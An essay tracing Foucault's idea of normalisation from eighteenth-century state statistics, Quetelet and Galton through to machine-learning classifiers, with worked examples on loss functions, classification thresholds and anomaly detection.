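# From state statistics to language models: AI and the power to define what is normal

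## What does it mean to say that AI continues the state's power to normalise?

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "normalisation" in the 1970s to mean measuring people against a norm, ranking them by it and acting on those who deviate. He found the practice in schools, barracks, workshops, hospitals and courts. Some critics of artificial intelligence now find it in software that recognises faces or processes language, and they argue that AI continues a power that older institutions, many of them public, have exercised since the eighteenth century.

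*The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020) argues that AI "easily extends" the "power of normalisation" of modern institutions, including bureaucracy, medicine and statistics, and that the companies that build AI are now taking over this power. Pasquinelli and Joler write that "the institutional norm has become a computational one". In their view, algorithms and data centres now classify bodies and behaviour where public registers used to. Their essay accompanies a diagram of machine learning as an optical instrument, in which light from the training data passes through the learning algorithm and then the lens of a statistical model, and is distorted along the way.

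Those few sentences hold three claims:

- **Claim A:** AI systems do what bureaucracy, medicine and statistics did before them, which is to sort people into normal and abnormal.
- **Claim B:** the norm changes its form. An office, a profession or a law used to lay it down; now an algorithm calculates it from data.
- **Claim C:** control of the norm moves from public bodies to companies.

Any one of them could hold without the others. A ministry could use an algorithm on its own servers to calculate norms, which would change the norm's form, but the state would still set it. A company could also run software that applies a legal category exactly as parliament wrote it.

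### Foucault's account of normalisation

*Discipline and Punish* (Foucault, 1977) draws many of its examples from eighteenth-century schools and armies. At the École Militaire, a French military school, staff reported at short intervals on each pupil's moral qualities and conduct. The reports decided the pupil's class, and pupils moved up or down as their reports changed. The "very good" wore a silver epaulette, the "good" one of red silk and silver, the "mediocre" one of red wool and the "bad" one of brown wool. For a time, the school also had a "shameful" class, whose members wore sackcloth and lived apart. Punishment depended on class too. Pupils in the top class faced arrest or prison, as soldiers would, while those in the "bad" class could be confined alone in a dark dungeon.

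Foucault identified five operations in such cases. The institution compares each person's conduct with that of the whole group. It differentiates individuals by a common rule. It measures their abilities and ranks them by worth. It presses all of them to conform to the same model, which Foucault called homogenising. Finally, it excludes people by setting a limit beyond which they count as abnormal. At the École Militaire, sackcloth marked that limit. The epaulettes there served both ranking and conformity, because they distinguished the pupils and gave each one a reason to become more like the best.

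A criminal court decides whether an act falls under a written law, and so whether it is permitted or forbidden. In the schools that Foucault described, by contrast, a pupil who could not do an exercise had committed a kind of offence. Under the rules of the Christian Schools, a French network of religious schools, a child who had failed to move up after three examinations had to sit on a bench for the "ignorant", in full view of the class. The usual remedy was more practice, such as copying out the catechism again. Foucault thought that norms suited a society of formally equal citizens, because placing everyone on one scale makes the small differences between them measurable and useful.

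Claim A therefore depends on what people and offices do with the output of a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Pasquinelli and Joler point out that police forces and smartphone makers both use face recognition. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares faces and tells them apart, but it doesn't rank people or require anyone to look more like the owner. If a police force stops whoever the software flags, the classification has consequences for those people, and this use resembles Foucault's barracks much more closely. The same program can serve in both settings, so its presence alone doesn't show that it normalises.

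### The page in *Abnormal*

According to Pasquinelli and Joler, Foucault observed that statistical power was already used in early modern France to measure social norms and separate normal from abnormal behaviour. They cite page 26 of *Abnormal*, the English edition of his Paris lectures of January to March 1975. The lectures concerned the people whom nineteenth-century experts called abnormal. The Collège de France's short summary of the course, *The Abnormals*, lists three figures: the monster, the incorrigible and the masturbator. In *Introducing Abnormal (1974-1975)*, Harcourt quotes Foucault's aim of turning from the mechanics of discipline to its "effects of normalization".

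Page 26 ends the opening lecture, which is about psychiatrists in French criminal courts. Under the penal code of 1810, these experts had to decide only whether the accused was insane at the time of the act. If so, there was no crime. In a 1905 circular, the ministry asked them to look instead for mental anomalies connected in some way to the offence. By the 1950s, the authorities chiefly wanted to know whether the accused was dangerous, whether punishment would have any effect, and whether a cure or readaptation was possible.

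Foucault read out reports from 1955 to 1974 in which psychiatrists wrote of psychological immaturity, a poorly structured personality or a weak grasp of reality, none of which is against the law. In a murder case with two suspects, the psychiatrists who examined the first, a prominent local man, recorded his degrees, his military service, and his tennis, hunting and sailing. Other psychiatrists described the second, a youth of eighteen or twenty, as immature and emotionally disturbed. Foucault concluded that the experts measure a person's character against a standard of healthy development and good morals, and that a court relying on their reports punishes that character more than the act.

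That is where the "power of normalisation" comes from. In the English wording given in Saada's *From Foucault to Foucault by Way of Canguilhem*, this power established itself "without ever resting on a single institution", through the interactions between several. Foucault does not discuss statistics there, and Kelly (2019), who surveys Foucault's use of the term in *What's In a Norm?*, finds no mention of statistics in *Abnormal* or *Discipline and Punish*. The citation therefore supports Pasquinelli and Joler's phrase but leaves their history of statistical power without a source. Lectures that Foucault gave three years later would have been a better source for that history.

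The page also counts against claim C. If the power to normalise never rested on a single institution, the state never held it alone and could not simply lose it. Elsewhere in the same course, *Abnormal*, Foucault (2003) described techniques of power that could pass between state apparatuses, other institutions and the family. Private employers were using such techniques by 1809. *Discipline and Punish* quotes workshop rules from that year under which a M. Oppenheim marked workers down for half a day if they left for more than five minutes without warning him, and forbade them to amuse their companions with gestures.

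Companies have graded people before, but it would be new for them to decide, for whole populations, categories that public bodies used to decide. Kelly notes that for Foucault normalisation favours those with the right to define norms, so each case requires establishing who holds that right, which may not be whoever runs the computers. The state also still classifies people, by Pasquinelli and Joler's own account. Earlier in their essay, they write that state institutions increasingly identify people by gender, race and class, and during the Covid-19 pandemic as sick or immune.

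### Starting from a model, starting from a distribution

In his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault took theft as an example and described three ways of dealing with it. Under the law, the authorities forbid theft and punish the thief. Under discipline, they add surveillance to spot people who might steal, and correction in prison to change those who did. Under the approach Foucault called "security", officials start by asking what the average rate of theft is in a town or social class, how much theft costs, and how much it costs to repress. They do not expect to abolish theft, but try to keep it within an acceptable range, near the average they regard as best for society.

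Discipline and security also derive their norms differently. A disciplinary institution starts with a model, such as the best way to load a rifle, and trains people to follow it. It classes those who can conform as normal and those who cannot as abnormal. In security, observers first record what happens across a population, then take the norm from the pattern they find.

Smallpox was Foucault's main illustration. The older response to an epidemic was to treat each patient and keep the sick away from the healthy. With inoculation, from 1720, and vaccination, from 1800, statisticians counted sick and healthy together and calculated the expected rates of illness and death. On Foucault's figures, two newborns in three would catch smallpox, and the death rate for the whole population was 1 in 7.782. Statisticians then broke the figures down by age, region, town and occupation, which gave each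 group its own "normal" curve. Children under three fared far worse than the rest, so doctors tried to bring their curve down towards the general one. Any success also lowered the general average, so the standard itself changed as doctors worked towards it. None of this required doctors to define an ideal patient first.

In a single lecture, Foucault suggested keeping the word "normalisation" for this statistical procedure and calling the disciplinary one "normation". As Kelly observes, he never used "normation" again, and "normalisation" can still refer to either procedure. He also did not think that one had replaced the other. He said that officials who want to manage the risk of crime still need surveillance, diagnosis and the classification of individuals.

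The smallpox tables limit what can be new in claim B. Pasquinelli's computational norm is one that an algorithm calculates from data, but eighteenth-century statisticians already derived norms from data and could even state one person's risk, given their age and place of residence. People had chosen those categories, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts its own parameters until it represents the training data well, and it may settle on combinations that no official ever named. If the form of the norm has changed, the change probably has to do with this difference. The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Antoinette Rouvroy went further and argued that computerised control is a different kind of power from disciplinary power.

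### Average, ideal and threshold

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "norm". Foucault took much of his thinking about norms from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher whose book on the normal and the pathological first appeared in 1943. Canguilhem argued, in Kelly's summary, that medicine cannot get its idea of health from statistics, because the average person is not perfectly healthy. If most adults in a town have bad teeth, bad teeth are average there but still unhealthy. Somebody has to judge what is good for people before a figure for what is common can serve as a standard.

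In his 1975 course, Foucault credited Canguilhem with three ideas, which Saada sets out. The first is that a general process of social, political and technical normalisation began in the eighteenth century. The second is that a norm gets its force from the demands it makes on people and is not a law of nature. The third is that people use a norm both to judge and to correct.

Body temperature, an example Kelly uses, shows that the word "norm" can mean different things. Suppose a school nurse takes the temperature of every child in a class. The mean of the readings is a norm in the sense of an average. The textbook figure of 37°C is an ideal, which the nurse treats as the mark of health even though hardly any child meets it exactly. If the school sends home any child above 38°C, that figure is a threshold. During an influenza outbreak the average rises, but the ideal does not change, and neither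 does the threshold unless the school changes its policy. A nurse who mistook the class average for the ideal would then conclude that a mild fever was healthy.

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault wrote that the rule may work as a minimum threshold, an average to respect or an optimum to approach. Kelly nevertheless argues that Foucault's norm is fundamentally an ideal, a model of perfection that guides action in some sphere of life, and never a statistical mean. The best evidence for this reading is Foucault's 1978 definition of disciplinary normalisation, which says that it begins by "positing a model, an optimal model". Kelly adds that statisticians adopted the vocabulary of the norm only at the end of the nineteenth century, after most of the period that Foucault studied.

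If the norm is perfection, nobody meets it, and everyone is abnormal to some degree. An institution that wants to treat only some people as abnormal must draw a line, and Kelly regards such a line, like the normal range on a temperature chart, as a rule someone has added to the norm. Because everyone falls short of the norm, the institution can always find a pretext for punishing someone, and the line provides that pretext in a particular case.

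Other scholars read Foucault differently. Mary Beth Mader holds that Foucault's norm is, or rests on, the mean of a statistical curve. Stéphane Legrand thinks Foucault left the word ambiguous on purpose, because the ambiguity is part of how norms work. The philosopher Ian Hacking, writing as a historian of statistics, treats the modern idea of the normal as both descriptive and prescriptive. Kelly, who reports all three views, replies that calling every norm statistical gives the disciplines that judge people a scientific respectability Foucault wanted to deny them.

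Kelly's reading of the norm as an ideal is the stronger one for the 1975 lectures and for discipline. It is less secure across all of Foucault's work, because his own list in *Discipline and Punish* includes "average", and in 1978 he described security as aiming at an average that officials consider optimal, which makes the average and the ideal the same number. The difference matters in practice for the argument about AI. If Foucault's norm is an ideal, a program that learns what is common in a body of data does not normalise anyone until somebody decides that what is common is also right. On Mader's reading, the program is much closer to normalising from the start.

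### The norm in language

Language was one of the first areas where people used "norm" in its modern sense. The Latin *norma* was a carpenter's square, and for centuries words derived from it meant much the same as "rule". According to Kelly, Canguilhem traced the newer meaning to French grammar in the seventeenth century. Grammarians had long looked for the rules of usage, but as the French state centralised, they came under pressure to establish a standard model of the language, which they called the norm. Unlike a rule, which requires or forbids a particular usage, a model shows what the whole language should look like. Official norms for the army, industry and sanitation followed. The adjective "normal" dates from 1759 and the verb "normalise" from 1834.

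The standard language, the variety that schools, offices and publishers treat as correct, descends from that model. Language technology is software that processes speech or text, from dialect recognition and translation to large language models. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer usually then trains it further to respond as the developer wants.

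Pasquinelli and Joler, writing in 2020, describe automatic translation as a search for the most common sequences of words across bilingual texts, but they do not mention large language models. Both of Foucault's procedures appear in how developers build these models. In the first stage of training, the model learns patterns from text that people have already written, much as the smallpox statisticians took theirs from recorded cases. In the later stage, the developer decides what a good answer looks like and trains the model towards it, which is closer to the rifle drill.

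## How did statistics turn the average into a standard for people?

Drawing smallpox curves for a population required counting it first. Governments did much of the counting, and "statistics" originally meant knowledge of the state. Gottfried Achenwall, a scholar at Göttingen, gave the name *Statistik* to the study of whatever noticeably affects a state's welfare. Pasquinelli, in *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, dates the word to 1749, the year of Achenwall's first handbook. *Jakob Bielfeld (1717–1770) and the diffusion of statistical concepts* (Ycart, 2014) quotes the English statistician Karl Pearson, who preferred 1752 and added that the subject had nothing to do with numbers.

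Achenwall's school described climates, constitutions and economies mostly in words. Its sympathisers called people who compiled figures instead "slaves of tables", according to *On the history of university statistics* (Sheynin, 2016). The numerical study of births and deaths, called political arithmetic, went back to 1662, when John Graunt drew conclusions about London's population from its weekly lists of deaths. It took over Achenwall's word, "statistics", only later.

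*Public amateurs, secret bureaucrats* (Hacking, 1990) describes how Prussian officials compiled tables that, by 1730, sorted the population into nine categories, including landlords, goodwives, journeymen, farmhands and maids. They later divided workmen into 24 occupations and classed buildings by whether the roof was tile or straw, which helped with taxation. Under Frederick the Great, the tables classed every person first as civil or military, and then as male or female. From 1745 they listed Walloons, French, Bohemians, Salzburgers and Jews separately, and by 1769 officials were routinely drawing up complete tables of Jewish households.

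These tables put people into categories and could single out a minority, but they set no standard. They listed farmhands and journeymen separately without treating either as closer to normal. The officials wanted to know how many people the king had and what they could pay or do. They were not yet doing the sorting that Pasquinelli and Joler place in early modern France.

In a decree of 2 January 1733, the king forbade publication of the population list because an enemy might learn from it how strong Prussia was. August Ludwig von Schlözer, who later held Achenwall's chair, suspected that rulers also had something to fear from their own subjects. "Statistics and despotism do not get along together," he wrote in *The Theory of Statistics* (1804), because many of a country's weaknesses are mistakes of government and the figures reveal them. One German free city stopped its weekly paper from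 printing births, deaths and marriages after the figures showed that the city was in decline.

Schlözer also gave an example of how counting could help the people counted. Now and then a mother or wet nurse smothered a baby in her sleep. No single parish could see how common this was, and each death looked like a rare private misfortune until the Swedish tables showed an average of 650 a year over nine years. Stockholm's medical board ordered models of an Italian device for preventing such deaths and sent them to the districts.

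### Quetelet's average man

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) turned such totals into a standard. As a young man, he learned probability theory in Paris, chiefly from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, according to the biographical entry *Quetelet, Adolphe*.

Astronomers used probability to deal with mistakes. If several of them measure the position of a star, their readings differ a little. Small errors are common and large ones rare, and a reading is as likely to be too high as too low. Each reading is therefore the true position plus an error:

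*x* = *μ* + *e*

Here *x* is the reading, *μ* the star's true position and *e* the error. Many readings, plotted by frequency, form a bell-shaped curve that peaks at *μ*. The height of the curve at *x* is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²), where *σ* measures how widely the readings scatter. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the average of the readings is a good estimate of the true position.

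In the early 1840s Quetelet applied this curve to people. An Edinburgh medical journal had printed the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers, and he worked out their average, which The Atlantic's *How the Idea of a 'Normal' Person Got Invented* (2016) gives as just over 39¾ inches. He then compared the number of men at each size with the number that the error curve predicted. The English scientist Francis Galton reprinted the comparison in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), scaled to 10,000 men. These are some of the rows:

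| Chest (inches) | Men measured | Men predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 31 | 29 |
| 36 | 322 | 323 |
| 38 | 1,305 | 1,333 |
| 40 | 1,882 | 1,987 |
| 42 | 1,148 | 1,096 |
| 44 | 160 | 221 |
| 46 | 38 | 16 |

The soldiers' chest measurements varied much as repeated measurements of one chest would if the person measuring were careless. Quetelet reasoned that if the measurements behaved like errors, they must be errors around a single type, which he called the "average man". In the equation, *μ* now stood for this type and *e* for how far a particular soldier was from it, so a man with a 36-inch chest and a man with a 44-inch chest were both imperfect copies of the average man.

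Quetelet himself treated the average as an ideal. In a passage quoted in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science 1796–1874* (2016), he wrote that the average man, if perfectly determined, could be considered "a kind of beauty". He regarded any departure from that average as deformity or disease.

Quetelet extended the method from bodies to conduct. According to *Tales of Statisticians*, he held that causes are proportional to their effects, so a man who can lift twice as much is twice as strong. Nobody can see a tendency to commit crimes, but a government can count the crimes each age group commits, and Quetelet's 1835 *Treatise on Man* has a chapter on the "propensity to crime".

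Astronomers' repeated measurements of a star's position have a true value to aim at, but the 5,738 chest measurements came from different men and had no such value behind them. A bell-shaped curve can arise without one. Chest size depends on ancestry, food, age, illness and work, and when many small influences add up more or less independently, the results tend to form the same shape. The average is then only the middle of the distribution. Gallagher (2020), in *Was Quetelet's Average Man Normal?*, applied eight modern tests to the chest data and disputed Quetelet's finding that they fit the curve well, but even a perfect fit would not have shown that the average was a true value.

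The average man might be physically impossible. The French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot pointed out in 1843 that averaging the sides of many right-angled triangles generally doesn't produce a right-angled triangle. For example, averaging a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another with sides of 5, 12 and 13 gives a triangle with sides of 4, 8 and 9. It has no right angle, because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. Similarly, the average height, weight, chest and limb measurements could fail to fit together in one body.

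Like the smallpox tables, Quetelet's average is an early case of the kind of norm that claim B treats as new. Pasquinelli describes the computational norm as "no longer validated from above, but statistically computed from below". Quetelet calculated the average chest of a Scottish soldier, 39¾ inches, from soldiers' measurements, and no ministry had prescribed it. He did this by hand, about 170 years before the software that Pasquinelli had in mind.

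### Galton's ranking

Galton admired the "marvellous accordance between fact and theory" in Quetelet's table of chest measurements. He kept Quetelet's curve but rejected his idea that the average was perfection. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) contrasts Quetelet's focus on the mean with Galton's social philosophy, which centred on deviation from it. *Hereditary Genius* divides men into classes by natural ability, in equal steps above and below the average. More than half of them fall into the two classes nearest the middle, which Galton called mediocre, but he was interested in the few at the top.

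In the 1880s Francis Galton introduced the percentile, the percentage of a group that ranks below a given person. An invented example shows how much this differs from Quetelet's approach. Five clerks copy a text by hand, and their employer records their speed. The average is 30 words a minute.

| Clerk | Words a minute | Distance from the average | Share of the other clerks who are slower |
|---|---|---|---|
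| Ada | 20 | −10 | 0% |
| Ben | 26 | −4 | 25% |
| Cleo | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Dan | 34 | +4 | 75% |
| Eve | 40 | +10 | 100% |

Quetelet would see Cleo as the model clerk, and Ada and Eve as equally faulty because they are equally far from the type, in opposite directions. Galton would see Eve as the best of the five, Cleo as mediocre and Ada as the worst. An employer who followed Quetelet would try to bring everyone towards 30, while one who followed Galton would keep Eve and look for more like her.

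Improvement also affects the two standards differently. Suppose every clerk speeds up by five words a minute. The average rises to 35, but Ada is still last. In principle, all five could reach the average by copying at the same speed, but if a ranking has a bottom place, somebody must always fill it.

The figures alone don't show which reading is right. If the same numbers measured mistakes per page instead of words per minute, Eve would drop from first to last in Galton's ranking. Someone first has to decide what is good, as Canguilhem argued about health.

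Galton believed that parents pass on ability much as they pass on height, and concluded that a nation could improve its stock if the people ranked highest in ability had more children and those ranked lowest had fewer. In 1883 he named this programme "eugenics". Pearson, who developed Galton's statistics, also took it up. Hacking compares him with Thomas Malthus, who had told the poor to have few children for their own sake, whereas Pearson wanted them to do so to save the rich.

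Eugenics did not follow from the numbers, however. In *Statistics and Social Critique* (2014), Alain Desrosières, a statistician and historian at the French national statistics office, describes two rival explanations of the social crisis in England between 1870 and 1890. One group cited statistics to blame inherited aptitudes and called for eugenic policies. Another surveyed how working-class people lived and used the results to argue for social reform. Desrosières notes that many socialists also supported eugenics, so the camps did not divide neatly into right and left.

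### Making people countable

To average or rank people, one must first treat them as alike in some respect. Desrosières sees statistics and democracy as sharing the assumption that citizens can be compared. "One man, one vote" counted a landowner and a labourer equally, but left women out. When the engineer Frédéric Le Play surveyed household budgets in nineteenth-century France, he covered only the popular classes, because it was still unthinkable to interview the bourgeoisie and compare them with workers. Twentieth-century surveys did compare social classes, and women with men, which made it possible to measure the differences between them.

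Deciding which people to count as alike takes a lot of work, and unemployment is one example. The International Labour Office defines people as unemployed if they have no work, are taking active steps to find some and could start immediately. But statisticians still have to decide whether one hour's work a week counts as work, whether registering at the unemployment office is an active step, and whether somebody who is ill is available. Each decision moves people into or out of the total. Desrosières holds that there are several defensible ways to count unemployment, and that choosing between them is always partly political. He does not conclude from this that unemployment is a fiction.

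France's consumer price index was based first on an ideal and later on an average. Until the early 1950s, unions and employers negotiated which goods a worker's family needed, and statisticians tracked the price of that basket. People called the index "normative" because it involved value judgements, such as whether a family needed tobacco. Statisticians then surveyed what households actually bought and moved to a "descriptive" index based on average spending. The question of whether to include tobacco returned around 1990, when an anti-smoking law was about to raise cigarette prices and officials suggested removing tobacco from the index. After protests, the statisticians published two indexes, one with tobacco and one without.

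Classifying people can change them, and their changes then alter the classification. Hacking calls this the "looping effect". In some cases a new classification helps to create a way of being a person that did not exist before, which he calls "making up people".

His first example was multiple personality. After a few sensational cases in North America around 1970, some psychiatrists began to use the diagnosis, and more and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms. Patients had two or three personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17. That average became part of the standard description of the illness, and patients moved towards it as therapists came to expect many personalities and encouraged them to produce more.

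This took more than a name. Hacking lists five things that interacted: the classification, the people classified, the institutions, the experts, and the knowledge that experts and the public shared. For multiple personality, these included clinics, training weekends, television talk shows, and a popular theory that child abuse was the cause. In 1986 Hacking wrote confidently that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities, as there were for gay people, but he visited such a bar in 1991.

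Hacking admits the example is "misleadingly easy", because many psychiatrists had always doubted that the illness was real. He does not think classification creates everything it describes. Obesity, he says, really has become more common. It is harder to tell whether autism has. The first count, in London, found 4.5 cases per 10,000 children, and some later ones found as many as 40, but researchers disagree over how much of the rise comes from wider definitions and more alert doctors.

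Looping also requires people to find out how others classify them, or at least notice how they are being treated. A Prussian farmhand could not try to live up to a table that the king kept secret. French conscripts knew that the army rejected men below a certain height. According to a biography from Utah State University, Quetelet detected fraud in draft records because the heights departed from his curve, with too many men just under the limit. The threshold had given some men a reason to be recorded as shorter than they were, but nobody was trying to be average.

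### Numbers as a tool of the weak

The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that the officials keenest on statistics tended to be those whose judgement outsiders distrusted, rather than the most powerful. An official whom everybody trusts can just decide, but one suspected of favouritism needs a method that seems to leave no room for personal choice, such as a calculation. Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit analyses more and more formal as rival agencies and interest groups challenged its projects.

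Desrosières applies Porter's phrase "tool of weakness" to people outside government. He argues that dominant classes often need no figures, because their position looks natural to everyone. People who want change have to make an injustice visible, and they do this by counting. Those who count are usually educated members of the middle class, who have the skills and the time, rather than the very poorest.

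French sociologists call this "statactivism". In *Statactivism* (2014), Bruno, Didier and Vitale distinguish between using statistics to denounce an existing state of affairs and using them to bring together people in different situations as one group with a common cause. In *O "estatativismo" como uso militante da quantificação* (2021), Didier and Bruno divide the practice into four kinds: exposing an institution's contradictions, bending its rules, identifying groups in struggle and proposing alternative indicators.

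One such indicator was the BIP40, a yearly measure of inequality and poverty that a French network of campaigners against inequality launched in 2002. It combined 58 statistical series on work, income, housing, education, health and justice into one figure. Politicians and the major media made little use of it, and the campaigners seem to have stopped publishing it in 2005. Desrosières thinks that it provoked useful discussion but faded because the work was demanding for volunteers and no university or public office took it over.

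Another new measure did far better. Economists had usually described incomes by tenths of the population. Thomas Piketty and some American researchers looked instead at the richest 1 per cent, and at smaller groups within it, and found that the incomes of a very small part of the population had pulled away from everyone else's. In 2011 the Occupy Wall Street protesters turned this finding into a slogan, "We are the 99%". The slogan also did what Bruno and colleagues describe, by putting a cleaner and a surgeon in the same group.

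Pilmis (2015), in *Des chiffres en lutte*, asks whether this liberating use of numbers is a reality or only a hope. On Desrosières's evidence it is real, but it depends on allies and institutions as much as on good arithmetic. Bad arithmetic can also gain political support. The 1840 United States census made it appear that insanity was widespread among black people in the North, while those in the South were sane and healthy, and defenders of slavery could present this as proof that slavery was good for black people.

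The case for counting is strongest against the idea that measuring people is always a way of controlling them, and weaker as a defence of Quetelet or Galton. The Swedish board wanted fewer infant deaths and the Occupy protesters wanted a fairer share of income, and neither needed to define a normal person. Even Pasquinelli, who traces a line from state registers to military algorithms, quotes the anthropologist Diane Nelson's view that numbers are entangled in both "oppression and emancipation".

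## How does a machine-learning system decide what is normal?

Quetelet studied one measurement at a time and could do the sums by hand. A machine-learning system may use hundreds of measurements of each person, and nobody writes down beforehand how to combine them. People still make decisions before and after the calculation, and each decision can introduce a norm.

Suppose a bank wants to find customers who use their accounts for fraud. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the usual method. The bank's programmers collect past accounts for which they think they know whether fraud occurred. They run a learning algorithm to look for patterns connecting fraud to other facts about each account, then apply those patterns to new accounts.

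### From cases to a score

The programmers first choose the cases. If they use bank accounts from the past five years, the program can only reflect what customers did in those years, and people without a bank account don't appear at all. Bechmann and Bowker point out in *Unsupervised by any other name* that Facebook data divides a society into users, whom researchers can study, and non-users, whom they cannot. Cleaning the data removes more. Bechmann and Bowker cite work on environmental sensors in the Brazilian rainforest, where scientists routinely discard readings outside a permitted range. This means that someone has decided which readings are implausible before any program looks for a pattern.

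The features come next. These are the facts recorded about each case, such as the size of a customer's payments and the time of day they are made. The program has to treat two customers with the same features alike, however else they differ. The bank may leave out a sensitive feature such as sex, but this often achieves little, because the program can reconstruct it from the other features. *Classification* gives the example of the website Pinterest. A visit to it was slightly more likely to come from a woman, which is almost no help in guessing any one visitor's sex. But a whole browsing history contains many such weak clues, and a program can combine them to identify a person's sex fairly accurately.

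The label is the recorded answer, here "fraud" or "honest". The bank cannot observe fraud directly. It knows what its investigators concluded about the accounts they examined, and it will probably count everyone else as honest. In other systems, the labels are openly matters of opinion. Pasquinelli and Joler describe how workers labelled ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that became the standard test for image recognition. The workers earned a few cents per task and sorted hundreds of pictures a minute into categories from an existing taxonomy. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen later found that one category, for failures, losers and unsuccessful people, contained about a hundred photographs. A program trained on those labels would learn to treat somebody's idea of success as something visible in faces and clothes.

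During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the program's parameters so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function gives each mistake a number, and the algorithm changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over all the cases. The result is a score. In the ideal case, it is the probability of the label given the features:

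*r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*)

Here *x* stands for the features of an account, and *Y* = 1 means fraud. A score of 0.3 means that about 30 in every 100 accounts with these features are labelled "fraud". The score is a group's rate applied to each member, as in an eighteenth-century smallpox table. But the groups are now so narrow that most combinations of features never occur in the data, and the program has to estimate their rates from similar cases.

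### Why the average favours the majority

When a system is trained to lower its average loss, a group's influence on the result depends on its size. In a simple example, 100 people share a voice assistant with one adjustable setting. The best setting is 10 for 95 of them and 20 for the other five, who have a different accent. If the loss is the square of the distance from each person's best setting, the average loss is lowest at the mean, 10.5, which is off by 0.5 for the majority and 9.5 for the minority. If the loss is the distance itself, the average is lowest at the median, 10. That setting is exactly right for the majority, and the other five have no effect on it.

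Modern models have millions of parameters or more and could often serve both the majority and the minority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may still neglect the minority. It writes the total loss as *L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀, where *L*₁ comes from the majority and *L*₀ from the minority. If the minority is small and varies little, *L*₀ hardly changes the total. A model that ignores the minority then lies very close to one that takes everyone into account, and the slope between them is almost flat, so training moves slowly from the first to the second.

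Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on an image-recognition task in which the minority made up about 3 per cent of the pictures. They trained a network on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. Over 30 runs, the network needed an average of 469 more passes through the data to get close to the model that served both groups, although the parameters of the two models differed by only about 0.6 per cent. They describe a few hundred passes in total as a standard training budget. A developer who stops there because average performance is good may have a model that has learned very little about the minority.

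Developers can avoid all of this because they choose what to minimise. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) trained models to keep the loss low for the worst-served group instead of on average. Their method gives more weight to cases with a high loss, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In a test on autocomplete software, minority users were more satisfied with this method than with the ordinary one.

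### The threshold is a policy

A score doesn't tell the bank what to do. The bank must choose a threshold above which it will freeze an account or send an investigator, and the sensible choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *c*ꜰ be the cost of flagging an honest customer and *c*ᴍ the cost of missing a fraudster. Flagging an account with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*ꜰ, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p**c*ᴍ. The bank should therefore flag the account if

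*p* > *c*ꜰ / (*c*ꜰ + *c*ᴍ)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If missing a fraudster is nine times as bad, it is one tenth.

Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000, or 1 per cent, are committing fraud. With a low threshold, the classifier flags 90 per cent of the fraudsters (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the honest customers (its false-positive rate). With a higher threshold, it flags 60 per cent of the fraudsters and 1 per cent of the honest customers. The last column shows what happens if the bank flags nobody.

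| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 900 | 600 | 0 |
| Honest customers flagged | 4,950 | 990 | 0 |
| All customers flagged | 5,850 | 1,590 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 38% | – |
| Fraudsters missed | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Customers classified correctly | 94.95% | 98.61% | 99% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier finds nine in ten fraudsters, but about 85 per cent of the people it flags are honest. There are 99 honest customers for every fraudster, so even a small error rate among honest customers produces thousands of false alarms. The table also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold, since the bank would classify the most customers correctly by flagging no one.

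Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids flagging 3,960 honest customers but misses 300 more fraudsters. This is worthwhile only if missing a fraudster is less than 13.2 times as bad as flagging an honest customer. The bank cannot determine from the data how bad one error is relative to the other, because that depends on what happens to the people flagged, who bears the losses from fraud, and how much the bank cares about either.

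British police forces use face recognition software to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in a national database. The software suggests matches when its confidence is above a set threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they had fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office says that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

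Only the threshold for a match had changed, while the software stayed the same. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has advised forces using live face-recognition cameras to keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", but according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, no law sets the threshold they must use. In May 2026 Biometric Update reported that forces still took different approaches. The same face might therefore count as a match in one town but not in another.

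### Anomaly detection

A classifier needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and there may be none for new kinds of fraud or network attacks. In those cases, programmers often use anomaly detection, in which the program builds a model of the ordinary cases and flags whatever fits that model badly.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In a few fields, such as physics, the concept is a known law, and sometimes a user lays it down, as a legislator does. Usually nobody knows it, and the program has to estimate it from the data. It calculates the density *p*(*x*), which is high where there are many similar cases and low where there are few. An anomaly is any case for which

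*p*(*x*) ≤ *τ*

where *τ* is again a threshold that someone chooses, for example so that 95 per cent of cases count as normal.

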